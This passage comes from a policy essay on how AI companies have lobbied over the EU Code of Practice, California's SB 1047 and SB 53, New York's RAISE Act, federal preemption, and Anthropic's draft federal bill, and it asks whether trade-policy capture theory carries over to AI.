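The claim about the final drafting stage comes from *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece critical of the companies. The rest is from the April report. Participants in the large meetings could not unmute themselves or type comments, so they could respond to a speaker only with emojis. The head of a writers' federation asked for a list of the other participants and never got one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.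 The organisers had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops, but sources said they didn't.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. A better defence is that the AI Act itself treats developers and civil society differently. Article 56 lets the Commission invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act didn't require civil society to be included. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily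 outweighed developers.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, had all the big technology companies as paying members. In June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). But insiders described the consultants' work as mostly organising meetings and collecting comments. The consultants also reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters, which gave them some chance to influence the text, but nobody has pointed to a summary that they slanted.

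### Three provisions, from draft to final text

The drafts are public, so it's possible to see what changed. The final version came out on 10 July 2025.

| Provision | Early drafts | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that every signatory had to assess (second draft) | Moved to a list for "potential consideration" | Still off the compulsory list, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further risks |
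| External evaluation | "Sufficient" independent testing before release (first draft) | Required before release, with exceptions | Required, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one |
| Copyright in datasets from other parties | "Due diligence" on whether the data infringes copyright (second draft) | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |

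The change on discrimination is the best evidence of influence. Google and Microsoft each submitted a paper to EU governments arguing, in identical wording, that discrimination should become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to express "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the Act.

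The drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the Act's preamble mentions discrimination as an example of what the most advanced models can cause. Both readings are defensible, and the companies' papers may have influenced which one the drafters chose. The final text partly reversed the change. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the Code lists discrimination as an example, but each company decides whether its own model poses such a risk.

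Copyright mattered most to the companies. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter, and a non-profit participant said that resistance to outside evaluation was nothing compared with resistance on copyright. The companies got the measure on other parties' datasets removed. They had less success on model output. The third draft asked for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, while the final text requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against it. Publishers and authors also lobbied hard. *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the publishers' association STM, reports that Spain and other governments wanted a comprehensive revision.

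External evaluation seems to have survived best. There are exceptions, and a company that wants to avoid outside evaluators has some incentive to search for them half-heartedly. But the final Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search, and a company that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first draft's "sufficient" testing lacked this detail and would have been easier to dispute.

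Company lobbying was one of several pressures on the text. The US government sent the Commission a letter against the Code in April 2025. The Commission had also begun to promise simpler rules and a more competitive Europe, and the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) described the Code's political situation as challenging. Attributing the weaker passages to the companies requires separating their lobbying from this wider political shift, which they encouraged but didn't create alone. The matching papers on discrimination come close to showing the intention and effect that Carpenter and Moss require. On the public interest, one could claim at most weak capture, as with the GDPR.

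### Who signed

The Commission published the first list of the Code's signatories on 1 August 2025. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on those subjects. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

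Before the final text came out, a civil society participant predicted that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. This person thought the drafters couldn't give the companies everything but had to give them enough to sign. The need for signatures gave the companies power, though less than advertisers had over Do Not Track. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from the Act, and it probably invited closer attention from the regulator.

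### Promises that later became rules

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that they let companies and governments try out practices before any become compulsory. In 2023 nobody had much experience testing whether a model could help build a weapon, and a legislature that prescribed a method would probably have got it wrong. Two years later the Code's drafters could draw on several published frameworks, and a 2025 Californian law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish one.

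The promise to protect model weights, which had the worst compliance score in 2025, supports this argument. The White House text included limited access, an insider threat programme and an "appropriately secure environment". The final European Code expands this into a long list of specific measures, such as encrypting weights and checking the background of staff with access to them, making it one of the Code's more concrete parts.

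The Code gives the regulator more information than it received in 2023, but it may give the public less. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to publish a report for every significant new model within scope. Under the Code, they send a detailed report to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The companies' frameworks may also have made stricter rules less likely, as Virginia's privacy law may have done. Once several developers had frameworks, a law requiring them was easy for developers to follow and for legislators to defend. Licensing powerful models would have been a much bigger step. But nobody can observe what the laws would have required if the companies hadn't gone first.

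### What policy experts noticed in 2024

Some experts had already raised this concern when the first frameworks appeared. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or teams from American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four experts from Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

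| Channel | Interviews | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate towards some risks and away from others, such as police or military use |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Funding research centres, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Control of information | 9 | Publishing little about training data, but many examples of responsible use |
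| Status | 7 | Politicians who want to be close to famous technology executives |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Paid content and jointly hosted events |

One interviewee said announcements such as Anthropic's framework and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another suspected large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would have little extra to do while competitors had to catch up. But only three interviewees discussed effects on competition. Most worried about "corrosive" capture, in which rules are too weak or never made.

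Two of the findings count against a simple story of capture. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI at that point. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes for bank regulators, although seven mentioned the influence of status. If the kind of cultural capture Wendy Li describes in trade policy had happened in AI policy by early 2024, these experts hadn't noticed it.

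The numbers show how many interviewees raised a channel, not how much it achieved. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list of channels probably prompted some of their answers. The sample also left out the experts who know most about company strategy, because they work for the companies. Wei and colleagues warn against using the results to predict what would happen once there were binding rules, and most of the important rules came later.

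In a newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion. They listed 27 patterns of capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, and the most common patterns were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and companies breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

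Interviews and news coverage both point to framing as a main channel of industry influence. But the press reports public arguments far more often than private meetings about a single paragraph, so an analysis of news coverage would favour framing even if it mattered less. An executive's claim that regulation stifles innovation is also only an attempt to influence policy, not evidence that a rule changed. Birhane and colleagues map such attempts across a wide field, while the successive drafts of the Code come closer to showing an effect on the rules.

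### A yardstick from OpenAI

Several of the experts in 2024 also worried that companies would choose how to measure safety. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers across the industry agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Using it was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

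To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text one word (or part of a word) at a time and records the probability *p* that the model had assigned to each word that actually came next. For a text of *n* words,

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If the model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. Its average uncertainty per word is the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models with lower perplexity have usually been more capable in other ways too.

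Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could appear to stay within the limit by training less on the kind of text the test uses. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. That stage can make a model much better at, say, finding security flaws without improving how well it predicts text.

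OpenAI's proposal seems different from the lobbying on discrimination or copyright. It would restrict OpenAI as well as its competitors, and no government has adopted it. The data behind the proposal, which OpenAI released earlier, has also been useful. In November OpenAI published figures on how its models' predictions had improved over several years, and METR used them to calculate that the improvement had become about seven times faster since early 2026. Outsiders could not have calculated this without the company's cooperation.

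Even so, a company that proposes a measure has an advantage. It knows how its own unreleased models score, so it can tell roughly when a limit would start to restrict models and whom it would affect first. OpenAI's published record measures how well its models predict its own private code. Using private code keeps the answers out of the training data, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the test. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have its own reasons to dislike the measure, but other researchers can examine Kaplan's objections. Their disagreement was more informative than the identical papers from Google and Microsoft, because one company had both a reason to look for flaws in the other's idea and the data to find them.

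Governments can't count on competing companies to disagree with each other. A regulator that wanted to use perplexity would have to choose the test text itself, keep it secret and run the test on the finished model. It would also need separate tests for whatever reinforcement learning added. For now, the companies know far more than any regulator about designing those tests.

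## Has lobbying changed binding AI laws?

California, New York and the EU weakened or delayed AI rules that companies had opposed, but lawmakers usually had their own reasons as well. Companies have more at stake in the wording of a law than in the wording of a pledge because they can't opt out of a law, whereas Meta could refuse to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Changes to laws are also easier to trace than changes in trade talks because legislatures publish successive versions of their bills.

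| Law | Earlier text | Later text | Who wanted the change | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The state could seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | The sponsor needed votes and the governor's signature |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No such ban | Google, Meta, OpenAI and investors, who opposed SB 1047 | Experts advised the governor to start with transparency |
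| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | A similar ban, and fines of up to $30 million | No ban, and fines of up to $3 million | Technology trade groups | The governor wanted to match California |
| EU AI Act, 2026 | Rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 | The same rules from December 2027 | More than 40 European companies | The technical standards were late |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their makers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, be able to shut it down, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

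In July 2024 Anthropic publicly offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The company wanted the state to penalise developers for causing catastrophes, rather than for neglecting prescribed precautions, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. In August legislators dropped the agency and most of the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, although the state could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Together, these events are better evidence of influence than anything known about the treaty clauses.

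Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, since a small model in a hospital or a power grid could also do great harm. That criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 covers only the most powerful models and puts its main duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. Newsom's worry about losing AI companies, which lobbyists encouraged, probably explains the veto better than his stated reason.

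SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The bill's approach came largely from a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto. A summer 2025 version also required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators deleted that requirement shortly before the final vote. Industry groups disliked the bill, but it is less clear who got the requirement removed.

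Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since described the company's approach to both bills as pragmatic. It pushed for the strictest rules that could realistically pass, and both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates criticised it for that, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026).

Comparing texts misses bills that never pass. In 2025 another Californian bill, AB 1018, would have required companies to test AI systems used in hiring and housing for discrimination. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns against corporate power, quotes a supporter of the bill who saw about a hundred people lobbying at the Capitol in the last days of the session and estimated that half were there to kill it. That estimate comes from an opponent of the lobbyists, but the California Chamber of Commerce did run a public campaign urging officials to "Keep California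 leading the AI race", and the bill's author postponed the vote.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill.

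New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it later. Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and added an office to oversee developers.

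Hochul had a good argument for the change, because matching rules in two large states are easier for companies to follow and harder for Congress to call a patchwork. Trump had also signed an order against state AI laws about a week earlier. But the California law she matched was the product of a veto that companies had lobbied for, so the industry's success in California lowered the standard in New York, regardless of what its lobbyists achieved there.

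### The AI Act's delay

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. The Commission proposed a delay that November in its Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers adopted it in 2026, postponing the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months. The duties for general-purpose models, which the companies had also wanted to pause, had already begun on schedule.

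The late standards could explain this delay without any lobbying. At most, the letter probably made an already likely decision easier.

The standards don't explain everything in the package. Under the AI Act, a company may decide that its system poses no significant risk even if it belongs to a listed category such as hiring, but it must register that decision in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop the registration duty as a simplification. Parliament and the member states accepted the change that had a strong practical reason, but they kept this duty, since dropping it would mainly have saved companies paperwork. Unlike the trade department's quiet edit to the draft AI Act in 2021, this proposal was handled in public, and opponents had time to object.

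### Overriding the states

American companies can also try to remove state laws altogether through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. Preemption works much like a digital trade clause, because both restrict what a legislature can regulate by settling the question at a higher level. As in a treaty, the exceptions are important because they determine which laws survive.

The comparison has limits, because Congress can repeal its own statute without asking any foreign government, and every state has members in Congress. A federal law also usually puts something in place of the state rules, whereas a data storage clause only prohibits certain rules without replacing them. The effect on states depends largely on whether the federal law sets a floor, which lets them pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which stops them even if the federal standard turns out to be too weak.

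In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The ban closely resembled a digital trade clause because it restricted state laws without setting federal rules in their place. Large technology companies supported it, while Anthropic opposed it. State attorneys general and governors of both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

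The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years had collapsed the day before. Even Ted Cruz, the ban's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once defeat was certain. By November Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not pass that either.

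Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House released a framework in March 2026 in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

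On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal regulation already overrides laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even though Congress never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was almost four months late. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that its main target had already changed.

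Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's businesses had lobbied against the old law for two years, and Polis had openly expressed reservations when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change. Still, the federal government got a weaker state law without winning a case or passing a statute. It similarly used threats to get source code promises from its trading partners.

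### A bill that safety groups changed

The main preemption bill now before Congress changed in the opposite direction. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

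The sponsors reworked the bill over seven weeks of feedback and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to a congressional press release on Capitol Releases, they narrowed its preemption of state law. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. States could not add new duties for developers on those subjects, but they could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws.

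In another release on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, credited the changes to "substantial engagement and feedback". As with Anthropic's influence on SB 1047, the evidence is a request followed by a matching change, though in this case the sponsors consulted many groups at once. Lobbying can strengthen a law when people who want stronger rules are heard before the text is final.

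Trahan went further on 19 November, calling for a federal floor that would let stricter state laws stand. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws as a group. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but that doesn't guarantee Trahan's version, because Trump will still be able to veto a bill he considers too strict. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard could follow.

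### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said the company had advocated them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

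Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, provided that the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court, in these steps:

1. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
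2. It must be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion of damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
3. The court must decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.
4. It must also consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, but Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie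 Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court would not have to weigh the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. He argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. This reply answers only part of the objection, because the draft barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

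Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints Cimino's statement and disputes it point by point.

| Subject | Cimino's answer | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Anthropic will rewrite the wording so that states keep a role in evaluators' standards and in a developer's ability to shut down a model | An override is acceptable only in return for a very strong federal standard, which this was not |
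| Blocking a model | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, as with urgent workplace hazards, but one that lets the government act when needed | Workplace law allows an emergency order without notice, and AI disasters may be irreversible |
| Size of the danger | The thresholds come from Californian law and may need another look | They were a compromise, and recent AI incidents have strengthened the case for lower ones |

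A concession in one law can become the starting point for the next. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million. SB 53 doubled it to $1 billion, and Anthropic's lawyers could then present the higher figure as an existing standard.

Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying as help for allies who are short of time. But a ready-made bill gives legislators a starting point that suits its author. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its concern for safety, though he also describes the company as protecting itself after the executive branch treated it unfairly. A developer treated that way could sincerely want courts to check the government's power, but that check would also make its own products harder to stop. Hashim acknowledges that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on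 security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research. The draft's provisions on these two issues would have restricted Anthropic too.

In a post in early December, Amodei conceded that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its preemption wording was too broad. He denied that Anthropic had abandoned strict regulation. 凤凰网科技 reports that he said the company would support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and power to delay unsafe models. He also said that federal preemption should serve mainly as a floor. This is a large change from the October text, and it came after critics had been able to read the draft. Anthropic's support for particular bills in the new Congress will show how much the change means.

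### Money on both sides

AI companies now fund opposing sides in elections. The figures below date from before most of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals will be higher.

| Political group | Money | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 | Candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws |
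| Meta's political groups | $65 million committed by February 2026 | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Brockman's donations are personal, although he is one of OpenAI's founders.

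Companies spend less on federal lobbying than on elections, but they lobby every year. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $3 million each. According to SOMO, 63 of Meta's American lobbyists in the first nine months of that year, or about 73 percent, had previously worked in government. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

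These sums show how much companies care, but they are a poor measure of what companies get. Meta's lobbying total also covers tax, privacy and children's safety, and disclosure forms don't divide the money by subject. Companies may spend most when they expect to lose, and they don't need to spend anything to persuade an official who already agrees with them. The proposed ban on state AI laws had rich supporters and lost 99–1 in the Senate. Anthropic obtained its amendments to SB 1047 with a letter, and writing a draft bill costs very little compared with a national campaign.

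Election results are also hard to interpret. AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, as Smith observes, so the Democratic victory can't be credited to Anthropic's money or counted simply as a defeat for Leading the Future. A better test would compare how similar legislators voted before and after a group spent money for or against them, though it would miss legislators who quietly drop bills to avoid becoming the next target.

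### Who supplies evidence to regulators?

American agencies also ask for written comments when they plan rules or want information, and anyone can send one. A common worry is "information capture", in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that only they can produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined who supplies evidence through these comments.

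The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 requests about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed mass campaigns, attachments and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources that these comments cited. They checked its output against 101 documents they had marked up by hand, and its accuracy in finding citations was between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. They then compared types of commenter using a statistical model that adjusted for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

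| Commenter | Citations compared with business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups are too small to be reliable. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more law and government documents than individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave the formal arguments to their associations.

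More than half of the 779 organisations and people in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Companies were not reliably more likely than others to cite themselves. About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between groups.

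Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That seems right, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A company that describes how its own model failed a test gives the agency new information without citing anyone, and a campaign group can cite thirty papers that all support its side. The study calls civil society groups "honest brokers" because they draw on many kinds of source, but this doesn't show that they presented the evidence fairly. The study also did not examine the content of the cited websites.

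The researchers also could not test whether comments changed any rules, since many of the requests have not led to one. The earlier research they review, on other subjects, is mixed. Several studies found that businesses have more influence than others on final rules. A study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to show a court that they considered it.

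Public comments also omit the contacts that companies prefer to keep private. Anthropic gave its draft bill to a few congressional offices, and the safety groups that objected to it learned of its contents through a leak.

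## Does the trade history carry over to AI?

Anthropic gave ground on its draft bill less than two months after outsiders first read it. The companies that wanted data flow clauses in trade agreements seldom had to give ground, because few people outside the trade offices were reading the drafts. The difference would fit a general rule that the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2012) gives in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues. Culpepper calls the bargaining over low-salience issues "quiet politics". If he is right, the trade history should carry over to the parts of AI policy that voters ignore, but not to the parts they argue about.

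### When business wins

Voters can follow only a few issues at a time, and governments worry about voters' opinions only on issues they think voters are following. On other issues, officials often leave technical questions to expert committees. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, points out that companies appoint or employ many of these experts, which gives business a built-in advantage as long as nobody outside objects. So business should do best when the public pays little attention and the work is technical and closed to outsiders.

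Officials' dependence on company information should help companies too. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of Culpepper's book, describes what managers know and policymakers don't as business's most fundamental advantage. A negotiator who can't check a company's figures has little choice but to use them or do without.

Another likely condition is unity within the industry. When companies disagree, officials hear the case against each company's position from a competitor that understands the business. Governments can also play divided companies off against each other. After the financial crisis, once the British government was clearly going to impose structural reform on the large banks, the banks each focused on their own problems with the plan and stopped fighting for the interests they shared.

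The evidence on unity is less straightforward. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith argues that politicians become more responsive to voters when business is united. He examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. According to American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, because the issues that unite business are often ones that voters care about. Swiss companies also lost public votes on immigration and executive pay despite being largely united. But Smith studied business as a whole, and a single industry can unite over a much more obscure issue, where unity probably helps most because few people are paying attention.

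### Six cases

The table applies the four conditions to six cases. "Yes" counts as 1, "partly" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, so a high score means the theory predicts that companies will do well.

| Case | Little public attention | Technical and closed | United industry | Officials need company information | Score | What companies got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA digital chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | The clauses they wanted, with fewer exceptions than in the TPP |
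| WTO e-commerce talks, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3.5 | No clauses on data flows, data storage or source code |
| JTC 21 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3.5 | Defeat in the two disputes that outsiders know about |
| Code of Practice | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | 3 | Weaker text on discrimination and datasets, but outside testing survived |
| GDPR | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 2 | Softer rules on consent, but heavy fines |
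| Preemption of state AI laws in Congress | No | No | No | No | 0 | No federal statute by early December 2026 |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The GDPR gets "partly" for attention because few people followed it before Snowden's disclosures and many did afterwards. The "no" for attention to preemption draws on hindsight, since the Senate voted 99–1 more than a year before AI became a large election issue. Preemption also gets "no" for information because Congress doesn't need technical data from companies to decide whether states may pass laws.

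The theory fits the extreme cases. Companies got the most where all four conditions held and nothing from Congress where none did. The theory also fits the GDPR, which falls in between. But companies did badly in two cases where the theory predicted they would do well. Hardly any voters followed the WTO talks, yet the United States dropped the industry's main demands after unions, consumer groups and a few members of Congress objected. Counting senators' attention as public attention could rescue the theory, but then it could explain almost any defeat after the fact.

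In both cases, someone outside the industry had the power to refuse and a reason to do so. Tai could withdraw American support at the WTO, and the European Commission had to check JTC 21's work against the AI Act. Culpepper's theory deals more with voters than with officials like these. The JTC 21 result may also look worse for companies than it was, because outsiders hear mainly about disputed drafts.

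Six cases can't prove a rule, and these were chosen because they left good records. The person who rated them also already knew the outcomes. Adding up the scores treats the conditions as equally important and independent of each other, which Smith's findings on unity give reason to doubt.

The GDPR allows a better test, because public attention changed while the law and most of the companies stayed the same. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, argue that high attention weakened foreign companies in particular, because EU institutions worried about their own legitimacy and listened more to civil society. An earlier version, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, which used leaked position papers and looked at five key parts of the law, adds that the expertise, money and connections that normally help American companies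 became liabilities. This explains the behaviour of Parliament better than that of the Council, where ministers still softened the text after Snowden's disclosures. That suggests closed negotiations help companies even when the public cares about the subject.

### How much does public concern about AI change?

Voters know much more about AI than they ever did about data flow clauses. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

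Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favouring faster AI adoption. This is weak evidence because Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, so a bad year for Republicans would have removed many of AI's supporters whatever voters thought of AI. The ballot measures are stronger evidence because voters were deciding on data centres directly.

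However, much of this concern is about data centres. In May, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion on whether a developer should report a dangerous incident within 72 hours or 15 days.

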